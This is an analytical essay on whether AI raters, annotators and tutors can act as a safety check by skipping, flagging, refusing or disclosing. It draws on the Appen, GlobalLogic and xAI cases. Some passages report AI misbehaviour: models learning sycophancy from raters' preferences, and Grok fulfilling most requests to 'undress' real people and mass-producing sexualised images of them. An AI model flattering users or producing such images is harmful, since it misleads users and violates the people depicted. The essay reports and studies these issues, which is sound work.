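# Whether human raters' ability to object or refuse works as a safety check

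## Raters, their jobs, and what a refusal can do

Raters are paid to judge the output of AI systems or label the data that goes into them. The large AI developers depend on this work and buy most of it from outside contractors. Raters read chatbot answers that no customer has seen, sort through violent and sexual material, and sometimes spend whole shifts trying to make a model misbehave. They may well notice a fault or an unethical purpose before anyone outside the developer does. They can object by skipping a task, complaining about it, quitting the project or calling a journalist. Whether objecting changes what a company builds or releases depends on details of the job that outsiders rarely see, such as what raters do all day and who pays them.

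Nobody has a good count of raters. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite a World Bank estimate that ranges from 150 million to 430 million data workers worldwide.

### Four jobs

To train its Llama 2 chat models, Meta had each preference rater write a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model and pick the better one, according to the company's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023). Raters often also mark how strongly they prefer the winner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no midpoint. Neither scale has a point for "both of these are dangerous". The ratings are relative, so a rater shown two harmful answers ends up recording a preference for one of them, unless the interface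 also offers a notes box or a way to skip.

An annotator labels raw data. They might outline a pedestrian so that a driving system learns to tell pedestrians from cyclists, or decide whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as clothing, an example from Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*.

A red-teamer deliberately tries to make the system misbehave. One typical job is to keep rewording a request until a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm, so that the developer can train the behaviour out. This work overlaps with preference rating. Meta told Llama 2's safety raters to concentrate on adversarial prompts, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the work it buys from data platforms, which lists both choosing preferred outputs and adversarial testing.

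A content moderator reviews posts, or the output of an AI system, and decides whether they break the rules. Du and Okolo report that one former moderator read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that moderators' decisions also become training data for automatic filters. A moderator may therefore be helping to build AI without knowing it.

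### How a rating reaches the model

Most developers turn raters' judgements into model behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the combined rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score new answers. Last, the developer adjusts the chat model to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chat model on the comparisons directly. Developers also use comparisons to evaluate models without changing them. Raters compare answers from two systems, and the developer judges which system is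 better by the share of comparisons each one wins.

Raters ordinarily object to a harmful answer by giving it a low rating. They risk nothing by doing so as long as the answer is harmful under the guidelines, and the rating helps train the model away from such answers. Skipping and refusing matter when a rater objects to the guidelines, the material or the whole project.

However, each rater contributes only a small share of the data. Vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. According to the textbook, clients should expect to discard a good part of the early batches, and developers buy millions of dollars' worth of data that they never use in a final model. A client that budgets for this much waste will hardly notice if a few dozen comparisons are missing.

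### Who works for whom

The client is the AI or internet company that buys the work and sets the guidelines. At least one vendor, and often more than one, stands between the client and the rater. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such vendors. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva worked from public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher.

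*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes one chain of contractors in detail. Google had a contract with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters working on Google's AI products in the spring of 2025. When it could not hire fast enough, it turned to staffing agencies, which supplied more raters and took a cut of their wages. Two people doing the same job for Google could therefore have different employers, neither of them Google. When asked about working conditions, Google said that Hitachi was responsible as the employer.

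Contracts vary along the chain. Some raters are employed by the vendor, often on short contracts. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 African data workers, nearly all of them content moderators, and 63 gave the length of their contract: 15 had less than three months, 22 had six to twelve months, and seven had no contract at all. Other raters are agency temps, who work for a staffing firm that places them with the vendor. At GlobalLogic, temps took home about two-thirds of what their colleagues earned. Freelancers pick up tasks on an online platform, which pays by the task and, Silva notes, only if the client approves the work. Most data workers in the Global South work this way, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). Some arrangements are mixed, as at Microsoft, which runs its own task platform but uses outside vendors to recruit the freelancers who work on it.

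Vendors need their clients far more than the clients need any one vendor. Silva found single clients that accounted for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided roughly 30% of the revenue of Appen, one of the older data firms, before ending the contract in 2024. A vendor that depends this much on one client has a reason to deliver what the client ordered and keep its raters' doubts to itself.

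### Skipping, flagging, refusing, disclosing

A rater who objects can skip, flag, refuse or disclose. Skipping means declining a single task and staying in the job. Flagging means reporting a problem with a task or an output through a channel inside the vendor or the client. Refusing means declining a kind of work or a whole project, alone or with others, at the risk of losing the job. Disclosing means taking the concern to a regulator, court, legislator or journalist.

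Of these, skipping depends most on software. In Label Studio, a widely used labelling tool, a skipped task goes to the next person and stays undone only if everybody skips it (Label Studio's *Skipping tasks*). Managers who use the enterprise version can forbid skipping or make single tasks unskippable (HumanSignal's *Skipping tasks*). Kayatasks allows five skips a day and asks for a reason each time, and its *What is the Skip Task feature?* lists unclear instructions and missing labels among the good reasons. Amazon's labelling tool has separate buttons for declining a task and for releasing it to somebody else, and AWS's *Understand Release, Stop and Resume, and Decline Task Options* gives blurred video frames as a reason to decline. Both companies had broken tasks in mind, so a rater who skips because they object to the work is using the button for a purpose it wasn't meant for.

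Any of the four acts could protect the public in three ways. It could block the work, so that the client never gets the data it needs. It could inform the client, who then fixes the model or drops the project. In this respect a skip or a flag is an oversight signal, like a rating or a label, because the client learns from it something about how the system behaves. Or it could alert outsiders who can put pressure on the client. The arithmetic below, which uses made-up rates for illustration, shows how differently these three ways work.

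### Why blocking fades and disclosure does not

Suppose a client sends out 1,000 tasks and 5% of raters decline any given one. On average, 50 tasks remain undone after the first assignment. The software reassigns those to other raters, 5% of whom also decline, which leaves 2.5. A third round leaves about 0.1. In general, N tasks with a decline rate of p leave N × pᵏ undone after k assignments, which shrinks quickly when p is small. Reassignment adds little to the client's costs, since the average task needs only 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05, assignments. For even half of the tasks to remain undone after three rounds, about 79% of raters would have to decline.

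This assumes that objections fall evenly across tasks, and they surely do not. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks are so vile that 60% of raters decline them, while nobody declines the rest. Then 30 remain undone after the first assignment, 18 after the second and about 11 after the third, and it takes eight rounds to get below one. A client in a hurry might be annoyed by the delay and delete the 50. But a client who wants them done will get them done as long as willing raters exist somewhere, and a company with 15 vendors can search widely. It can also hand some of the rating to another AI model. Blocking the tasks therefore requires something close to a collective refusal across vendors.

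The same 50 skips are much more useful as information. If raters on such a project normally skip ten tasks in 1,000, 50 skips are far more than chance would explain, and a manager can open the skipped tasks to see what they have in common. This only works if someone logs the skips. Label Studio lists skipped tasks in a separate column, but on the platform of iMerit, another data vendor, a skip creates no new entry in the task's stage history, according to iMerit's *Skipping*. Without a log, the client receives only a finished batch of 1,000 labels, all from people who did not object. In preference data, a rater who skips a vile comparison also removes their own judgement from the training data and leaves the choice to someone who minded less.

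Disclosure works the opposite way, because one person is enough. If 500 raters work on a project and each has a 0.5% chance of disclosing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. With 10 raters it is about 5%. If a journalist wants two sources before publishing, the chance of finding them is about 71% with 500 raters and 0.1% with 10. A client could therefore greatly reduce its exposure without threatening anybody, by letting very few people know what a project is for.

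The 92% figure is too optimistic because it assumes that raters decide independently. Raters on one project tend to share a vendor, a contract, a set of instructions and a secrecy agreement. One dismissal can frighten them all, and if nobody has explained the project, none of them has much to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared cause silences everyone, and that otherwise each rater has a 1% chance of disclosing. The average rater's overall chance of disclosing is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does so drops from 92% to about 50%. If the chance of shared silence is 90%, and each rater otherwise has a 5% chance of disclosing, the average is again 0.5% but the chance of any disclosure is 10%. Hiring more raters would not help in that case, because the chance would still be 10% with 5,000 of them.

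### Five conditions

Conditions that all the raters share therefore matter more than the number of raters. For an objection to protect anyone, the rater has to know what the task is for, recognise the harm in it, and be able to act without ruinous consequences. The objection then has to reach someone with power over the project, and that person has to change course. If each of these five requirements held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones held, an objection would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

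Annotators often do not know the purpose of their work from the start. Privacy International recounts a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found Kenyan annotators on the platform Remotasks labelling clothes and pedestrians for projects with code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". They did not know what they were training, or that Remotasks belonged to the much larger Scale AI. In consultations for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, African participants said that annotators draw boxes and polygons without being told what the dataset will be used for.

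Recognising harm takes time and some background knowledge. Moderators told GIZ's researchers that they have seconds for each item, in queues of hundreds or thousands. Some harms also can't be seen in any single task. The RLHF textbook warns that models can learn sycophancy from raters' preferences, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them too readily. Each comparison looks harmless because the rater has only chosen the answer that was nicer to read, so nobody would think of skipping it.

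The survey by Pidoux and colleagues has the starkest figures on what workers risk by objecting. Of the 63 people who answered a question about the problems of the job, 52 (82.5%) named fear of reprisal for speaking up, and 42 named strict confidentiality agreements. But a moderators' union spread the questionnaire through its own network, 83% of all respondents were out of work at the time, and most had worked for a single vendor, Sama, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Nearly all respondents were moderators, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concedes that direct evidence about the conditions of preference raters remains limited. Still, it is easy to see why people on three-month contracts would be afraid, and even a rater with a secure job has to deal with vendors that judge quality by how often a person's answers match everyone else's.

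An objection also has to reach someone who can act on it. Du and Okolo write that subcontracted workers often have no clear channel for grievances, and GIZ describes concerns that pass through layers of managers and stay unresolved. Bypassing those managers can be risky. In February 2025, Ricardo Levario, a GlobalLogic rater and union organiser, sent a whistleblower complaint to the parent company, Hitachi. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on the Monday morning, and that Levario had lost the job by 1 pm. The dispute was about union organising, not harmful output, but a rater with a safety concern would have had to use much the same route.

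Whether the person at the top changes course depends partly on what they think raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three views. On the first, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers lose nothing by overruling them, and an objection is just an error to correct. On the second, raters supply independent evidence, for example about whether an answer is harmful, so ignoring them is irrational. On the third, raters have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, and their verdict binds the designers to a degree even when the designers disagree. Coyne thinks this last view needs a random or representative pool and the developer's consent, which the usual vendor contract does not provide. A client that tests raters against its own answer key is treating them as an extension of its own judgement, even if it says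 otherwise in public.

All five conditions held in at least one well-documented case. In *When Workers Want to Say No*, DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024) describe DataWorks, a small data-services firm they run inside a university. It pays its annotators a salary with health insurance and lets them talk to clients directly. The annotators had also taken a weekly workshop on machine learning and its harms for three and a half months. A client, a researcher from another institution, then asked them to label short statements as African American Vernacular English or not. An algorithm had written some of the statements, and the client wanted to know how well it had done. The annotators, all Black Americans, found much of the material sexual, homophobic or racist. Then they began to ask who would want software that can identify Black speakers. They paused the work, on full pay, and asked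 to see the client.

The first meeting went badly. Some weeks later the client came back with a profanity filter, a way to mark items as "concerning" and a box for comments, and the annotators completed a first batch. The second batch, months later, still contained offensive material, so they stopped again. This time the lead investigator came to answer their questions, had the data cleaned under a stricter protocol, and signed an agreement the annotators wrote on what the data could and could not do. They finished the job only after that.

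It is a real success, but hardly any commercial raters work under such conditions. The client had picked DataWorks over a crowdwork platform because it wanted to handle the project ethically, and the university helped pay the wages. Even so, it took two stoppages to get one filter to work, and DiSalvo and colleagues admit that such an agreement is nearly impossible to enforce.

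## Google's Gemini raters and the loss of the option to skip

Unlike the DataWorks annotators, Google's contract raters can't halt a project and ask to see the client. They could at least skip tasks they didn't understand until December 2024, when Google withdrew most of that option. A year and a half earlier, a rater at one of its vendors had warned Congress that the work was going too fast to be safe.

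### The letter to Congress

In February 2023, Google began moving Appen's raters, who had scored its search results for years, to Bard, the chatbot it later replaced with Gemini. Bard opened to the public in March. Each rating task had a time limit. Michelle Curtis, a rater in Idaho, said the limit could be five minutes for a detailed answer about the origins of the Civil War, according to the June 2023 news report *Raters helped train Googles AI. But after speaking out, they were fired*. A Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2023) cites internal documents with deadlines as short as three minutes.

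On 15 May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater in North Carolina, wrote to two senators who were about to lead a hearing on AI. He told them that raters often lacked the time to evaluate longer answers, and that their exploitation "could lead to a faulty and ultimately more dangerous product". On 31 May Appen fired Stackhouse, Curtis and four others, citing "business conditions". In Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), Curtis said this was absurd because Appen was hiring and asking colleagues to work more hours. The union, which organises both Google's employees and its contractors, filed charges on 14 June with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Nine days later Appen offered the raters their jobs back with back pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge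 Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

Appen gave in before anyone had ruled on the charges, so retaliation was never established. It is still the most likely explanation, because a company that lacks work for six people rarely finds enough within a month. It is less clear what Appen was retaliating against. The letter had gone out sixteen days before the firings, but the same people had also spent nearly a year pushing for better pay, and the union's charges were about organising. Stackhouse didn't separate the letter from the pay campaign. He argued that underpaid people working under short time limits miss errors, so a complaint about working conditions is also a complaint about safety.

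The letter got some attention. That September, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey led a group of lawmakers who questioned Google and eight other companies about their data workers (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). Google answered that the matter was between the raters and Appen, which it held responsible for their pay and even for the tasks they received.

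In a later statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union, Stackhouse said that Appen let raters "release" a task if the timer was too short. But an automated system tracked their productivity, and a rater who released too many tasks could lose access to the account, and so to paid work, for days or weeks. Raters could therefore safely release a task now and then, but not most of a bad batch, which is when the option would have mattered.

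The six reinstated raters worked under the Google contract that ended in 2024. The Alphabet Workers Union called them "a canary in the AI coal mine" when the news came. There is no public evidence that the letter influenced Google's decision, and it seems unlikely that Google would end a contract worth nearly a third of Appen's revenue to punish six people. The effect on the six was still much the same as punishment, because the vendor that had reinstated them could offer those jobs only as long as Google kept buying.

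### The skip rule

GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary that took on much of the Gemini work, used to tell raters who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt to "please skip this task". The new rule, from December 2024, reads: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Google now wanted raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both rules, drawing on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch.

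Raters could still skip a task, but only if a large part of the information was missing or the task contained harmful content that they needed a special consent form to evaluate.

Neither version of the rule let raters skip a task because they thought the work was wrong. The old rule let them skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, and one contractor objected to the change because they had thought the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". But raters could also use the old rule when they had other objections. A rater who felt uneasy about judging medical advice could truthfully say they were no doctor and skip the task. From December 2024, they had to give a rating.

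Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that someone without expertise can still judge whether an answer is well laid out. It saw no reason why the change should make Gemini less accurate. This defence is reasonable as long as Google separates judgements of layout from judgements of fact. Suppose 100 pairs of medical answers each contain one sound answer and one with a dangerous error. Raters who know the field pick the sound answer 90% of the time, and everyone else guesses. If 40 of the pairs go to people who are guessing, raters pick the sound answer about 74 times (54 + 20). If Google reads the notes and discards those 40 ratings, raters pick the sound answer in 54 of the remaining 60 pairs, or 90%. The harm in the new rule therefore depends on what Google does with the notes, and Google didn't mention them in its reply to Engadget.

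Raters who don't know the subject probably do worse than chance. *An overview of SGE* (Venkatachary, 2023), Google's paper on the experimental search feature that became AI Overviews, reports that human evaluators trust fluent, conversational answers more and catch fewer of their errors. A rater who knows nothing about oncology will tend to choose the answer that reads better. If the wrong answer is usually the more fluent one and such raters pick the sound answer only 35% of the time, the sound answer wins 68 times out of 100 overall. More ratings of the same kind would not correct this, because the errors all favor the more fluent answer.

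One advantage of the new rule is that a note records when a rater judged an answer without knowing the subject, while a skip may leave no trace. Skips can also bias the data in their own ways. For a client who reads the notes, the new rule might be more informative than the old one.

### What ten raters told the Guardian

In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal published an article in the Guardian based on interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Bansal quotes Antonio Casilli, a sociologist in Paris who studies this kind of labour, and he reproduces the whole article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

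One rater had 30 minutes for each task when she started in early 2024, but only 15 about six months later. Each answer ran to about 500 words, sometimes more, and raters commonly compare two. Reading 1,000 words usually takes about four minutes, so the change cut the time for checking facts and applying the guidelines from roughly 26 minutes to 11. The rater began to doubt the quality of her ratings. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who joined in the autumn of 2024, was first told by her managers that quality mattered more than speed. Within days they were asking why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she wasn't an expert on the subject.

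Ten people out of well over a thousand is a small sample, and those who talk to a journalist are likely to be the unhappy ones. But a larger survey of 160 data workers in the US, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found similar problems. More than half of those who work to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. The union helped run this survey, so it isn't a neutral source either, but the sample would have to be very skewed for a rare problem to show up in 87% of responses.

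The exception for harmful content also looks weaker in practice than as written. In the spring of 2024, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job that a recruiter had called "writing analyst." She ended up flagging violent and sexual material generated by Gemini, at first occasionally and later full time, with ten minutes per task. Nobody had warned her about this work or asked her to sign a consent form when she started. According to Fraizer, she at one point received a waiver acknowledging that the work could damage her mental health, and she chose not to sign it. GlobalLogic let the matter drop and kept her on, but she still had to work with the same kind of material. If the missing form had triggered the exception, she should have been able to skip that material, though her project may have had other rules.

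After one rater had judged a task, GlobalLogic gave it to others, and if the ratings differed, the raters met to settle on an answer. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the Guardian that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or more motivation tend to sway the group. These meetings can hide a safety objection from the client. If one of two raters thinks an answer is dangerous but gives way, the client receives two matching ratings and has no reason to check the answer again. Keeping both original ratings would preserve the objection, even if the raters later agreed on a final answer. In the spring of 2025, Fraizer also reported that GlobalLogic's content moderators had to stay 97% accurate while managers forbade them to ask each other too many questions.

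The Guardian also saw a document from April 2025 in which GlobalLogic gave raters new safety guidelines. Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies no longer counted as safety violations if the model was repeating the user's input. Sawyer said that until February the model had not been allowed to use racial slurs at all. Now it could repeat a slur from the user's prompt but not introduce one.

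Google denied that its policy on hate speech had changed. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can keep its policy and change how raters apply it. The published rules had also changed slightly in December 2024, when Google added a clause to its prohibited use policy that allows exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm, as in art or education. There are decent reasons for such a rule. For example, someone who asks Gemini to translate an abusive message they received needs the translation to include the abuse. But raters often can't see why a user typed something, so they can't tell whether the user received the message or wants to send it.

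The change also took away the simplest way to object. Under the old guideline, a rater who disliked a repeated slur could correctly mark the answer as a violation, but the same mark is now a mistake and may count against the rater's accuracy, even if their opinion of the answer hasn't changed.

Another episode suggests that raters notice many problems and that little may come of it. In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and within weeks one of them had advised a user to put glue on pizza. A GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that people who had worked on the model "weren't really that surprised", since they had seen plenty of strange output. He said Google focused on quality immediately after the public ridicule, but that this didn't last. He was speaking in hindsight, and he didn't say that anyone had reported this particular fault.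 But if his general account is right, raters knew about the model's strange output before the launch, and Google acted on the problem only after the public ridicule.

### The survey, the firings and the layoffs

The open conflict at GlobalLogic was about pay. On 21 January 2025, Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who led a team of the better-paid "super raters", and other union members used the company's chat channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey on pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of social channels during working hours. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encourages people to share jokes and memes but says talk about "what's fair, money and days off" is not really appropriate for work (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*).

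Levario took a complaint to Hitachi and lost his job the next working day. GlobalLogic told him he had broken the new policy. When managers raised his team's workload, another super rater, Michael Bailey, said it would be nice to have the laid-off colleagues back. Managers called him to a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded, and GlobalLogic fired him after finding the recording in a private union chat. It also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might cost them the right to join the union. Fraizer, who reports all three cases, says union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal.

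None of the three had objected to an unsafe answer or refused a task, so their cases aren't evidence of how GlobalLogic treats people who raise safety concerns. But other raters can see from them what can happen to people who speak up about anything, and a rater considering a complaint about chemotherapy answers would probably take that into account. Sawyer and Jackson-Artis criticised safety under their own names in the Guardian. Several others would only talk anonymously, and one said this was for fear of reprisal.

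The NLRB has not settled whether the firings were illegal. The union's first charge, from 18 February 2025, alleges retaliation and coercive rules. It was still open that December, according to the NLRB's docket *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). A second charge, filed on 30 May 2025 over a discharge, was open in April 2026, according to the NLRB. An individual in Florida filed a third charge, also alleging retaliation and coercive rules, which was open in late November 2026, according to the NLRB's docket *Global Logic Inc* (2025). That docket doesn't give the person's job, so the charge may not involve Google's raters. None of the three dockets lists a ruling. The board had too few members to decide cases when Fraizer wrote in May 2025, but OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* noted in December 2026 that it had regained its quorum,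 so the lack of members no longer explains the wait.

The survey, the ban and the recording behind the first charge are all on record, and by Levario's account GlobalLogic gave his breach of the ban as the reason for firing him. Whether the ban was lawful is still undecided. US law generally protects employees who discuss their pay, and an employer that allows talk about films and pets at work has to allow talk about working conditions too. In 2023 the union named Google as a joint employer alongside Appen, but the two union charges of 2025 name only GlobalLogic and Hitachi, so even a complete victory would not oblige Google to do anything.

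The mass layoffs are weaker evidence of retaliation. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about unequal pay, according to an AFP report in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*. But the company had been cutting staff since the start of the year, and workers estimated that about 1,500 raters remained by that September. Most of the 250 are very unlikely to have led the complaints. Falling demand or a shift to automatic rating, which GlobalLogic's raters had reason to expect, would explain the cuts equally well. A manager could still have used a general layoff to get rid of a few troublesome people, but nobody outside the company can tell without the list of names and the reasons for choosing them.

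### Do the ratings reach the model?

Google has answered several of these stories with nearly the same sentence. In an older post about its search raters, it wrote that ratings "don't directly impact how a page or site appears in Search". By December 2024 it was saying that the ratings did not directly affect "our algorithms", and in its reply to the Guardian it extended this to "our algorithms or models". Google described the ratings as one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work.

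If this is true and no rating ever teaches Gemini anything, a rushed or ignorant judgement about bladder cancer can't teach it the wrong treatment, which should calm some of the fears about bad ratings. But a conscientious rater also can't teach Gemini to avoid a dangerous answer by marking it down.

Google's own publications make the broad version of the claim hard to believe. In 2023 Venkatachary wrote that the search raters' ratings don't directly affect the output of the AI search feature "but are used to train the LLMs", the large language models behind it. Google's later statements are almost identical but omit the part about training. The 2023 wording rules out only that a rating immediately changes an answer, which nobody had alleged.

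A US court reached a similar finding about ordinary search. Its September 2025 opinion on remedies in the government's antitrust case, quoted in Hobo Web's *DOJ v. Google Disclosure*, described RankEmbed, a family of Google ranking models, as trained on search logs and on scores from human raters. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that AI Overviews rely on the core ranking systems to find the web pages that support a summary. Raters' scores can therefore influence which pages an overview uses, even if they aren't used to train the model that writes it.

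Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. A training summary from Google (2026) also lists human-preference data. Neither document identifies who supplies Gemini's preference data. It could be GlobalLogic's raters, another vendor's, or Gemini's users. GlobalLogic's workers are plausible candidates because of how they describe their work. Levario often rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, and Jackson-Artis entered information into a model. Google's reply to the Guardian was about "quality raters", and it may well be accurate for people who only score outputs but inaccurate for colleagues who do more than that.

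Good evidence also supports the part of the statement about measurement. The 2025 paper on AI Overviews mentions the rating programme only as a form of testing before launch, and a presentation in *AIRS* by Jagnik, Yang and colleagues on Google's search evaluation team shows ratings being combined into metrics that guide launch decisions. Ratings can therefore matter a great deal without being used for training, because a new version may not ship if enough raters dislike it.

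Raters' objections can have little effect because their votes are averaged. Suppose Google compares a new version with the current one on 10,000 prompts, and the new one wins 53% of the time. On 20 of those prompts it gives advice that could seriously injure someone, and the raters catch every case and vote for the other answer. Had those 20 answers been harmless, the new version would have won perhaps 11 of them, and its score would have been 53.1%. The raters' objections lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the launch goes ahead. Human ratings are also now a small part of the total. Jagnik and colleagues report that language models produce more than 100 million ratings a day for the search team. If all of GlobalLogic's 1,500 raters worked on nothing else, at 15 minutes per task, they would add 48,000 in an eight-hour day, or about one for every 2,000 automatic ratings.

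Rare and serious faults need to be counted separately, or a person needs to read the individual cases. Google DeepMind says that its staff manually reviewed the answers flagged by automated safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro to look for dangerous material. Specialist teams from outside the model's development group also attacked the model and reported what they found. A GlobalLogic rater who sees a dangerous answer can give it a low score and, since December 2024, has also been able to attach a note about the limits of their own knowledge. Google has not told reporters whether anyone reads those notes.

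## xAI's tutors and the warnings before Grok's sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, directly hires people to rate its chatbot, Grok. It calls them AI tutors, and its in-house human data team manages them. xAI therefore can't answer questions about its raters by pointing to a vendor as easily as Google could point to Appen or Hitachi. If raters' objections fail mainly because the raters work for a vendor, xAI's tutors should have had a better chance of changing something than GlobalLogic's raters.

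xAI had about 1,500 tutors in September 2025, some of them employees and some contractors, and advertised $35 to $65 an hour for the work, according to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*. Unlike the Kenyan annotators on Remotasks, they knew who they worked for and what they were training. During 2025 some of them also saw how Grok handled sexual requests. At the end of that December, Grok began turning out sexualised pictures of real people by the million on X, Musk's social network.

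### How the advice to skip changed

Most of what outsiders know about the tutors' instructions comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for which the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Three people told them that xAI originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so that the chatbot would not learn how to make it. Google had meant its skip rule for raters who lacked expertise, whereas xAI used skipping as a safety measure. A tutor who disliked the material could therefore avoid it by following the company's instructions.

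In the spring of 2025, weeks before Musk left his government job, the human data team received a waiver that included a pledge to work with profane and sexual content. It warned of "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" that might traumatise them. Some took the waiver as a sign that xAI would now produce whatever kept users talking. Soon after Musk returned to the company, human resources sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. Two people said the advice to skip had also changed by the summer.

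One employee on Grok's image generator learned that labelling AI-made nude images of people was now allowed. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Another employee, on audio, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. A manager described a sudden stream of lewd recordings, some of them from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas.

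Labelling sexual material doesn't necessarily teach a model to produce it, so the reversal may be less damning than it looks. To train a model to refuse sexual requests, a developer needs people to label the requests it should refuse. Any filter that checks the model's output needs labelled examples too. If tutors skip this material, those labels can be missing. Skipping also doesn't remove the model's ability to draw nudity, because an image model learns what bodies look like from huge collections of pictures before tutors see its work. If the image worker's estimate holds for the whole period, Grok was already fulfilling most undressing requests in the spring, when the advice to skip may still have been in force.

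The purpose of the labels matters more than their subject, and the evidence about purpose counts against xAI, at least for audio. The sexual recordings turned up while the team was training Grok to take part in sexual conversations. Musk was repeatedly pressing in meetings for more "user active seconds", a measure of how long people talk to the chatbot. Within weeks of his return, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion with instructions to be jealous and sexually forward. The evidence for images is thinner and rests largely on one person, who had permission to label nudes and watched Grok comply.

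The waiver also rightly warned people what the work might involve, which GlobalLogic hadn't done for Rachael Sawyer before she started. But someone who has agreed in writing to work with sexual content is in a weak position to object to it later. Siddiqui and colleagues don't describe anyone who refused to sign, so it isn't clear whether xAI would have kept such a person on, as GlobalLogic kept Sawyer.

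The question to job candidates may have mattered more in the long run. It spares people a job they would hate, but it also screens out likely objectors. Suppose 10% of tutors would skip an undressing request if they could. The company then replaces half of its tutors with recruits who have said they are comfortable with such material, of whom only 2% would skip. The overall rate falls to 6%. A manager who watches the skip rate for signs of trouble would think there was less of it, even though all tutors can still skip requests.

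### Project Skippy

In April 2025 xAI asked tutors to film their faces for a training exercise called Project Skippy, and several declined to sign the consent form. Futurism, referring to an earlier Business Insider story, says tutors were unhappy about being asked to scan their faces. There is no public account of xAI punishing those who declined.

Tutors can refuse to hand over their own faces much more effectively than they can refuse to train a capability. Only they can supply their faces, so withholding them protects them whatever their colleagues do. If a tutor refuses to label a picture for an undressing request, the next tutor in the queue can label it, and the person at risk is a stranger in a photograph uploaded by a user, who was given no consent form to sign. A company also has an obvious legal reason to ask before it uses an employee's likeness, but tutors don't ordinarily have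 a veto over what a product may do.

At least some of xAI's tutors were willing to refuse when they were given a form and their own interests were at stake, but they had no comparable way to refuse on someone else's behalf.

### What the tutors flagged

An investigation by Business Insider (2025) made the tutors' experiences public in September 2025. Its reporters interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, 12 of whom had encountered sexually explicit material in their work, including requests for AI-made child sexual abuse material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). The proportion may not hold for the whole team, but 12 people are too many for this to be one tutor's bad luck.

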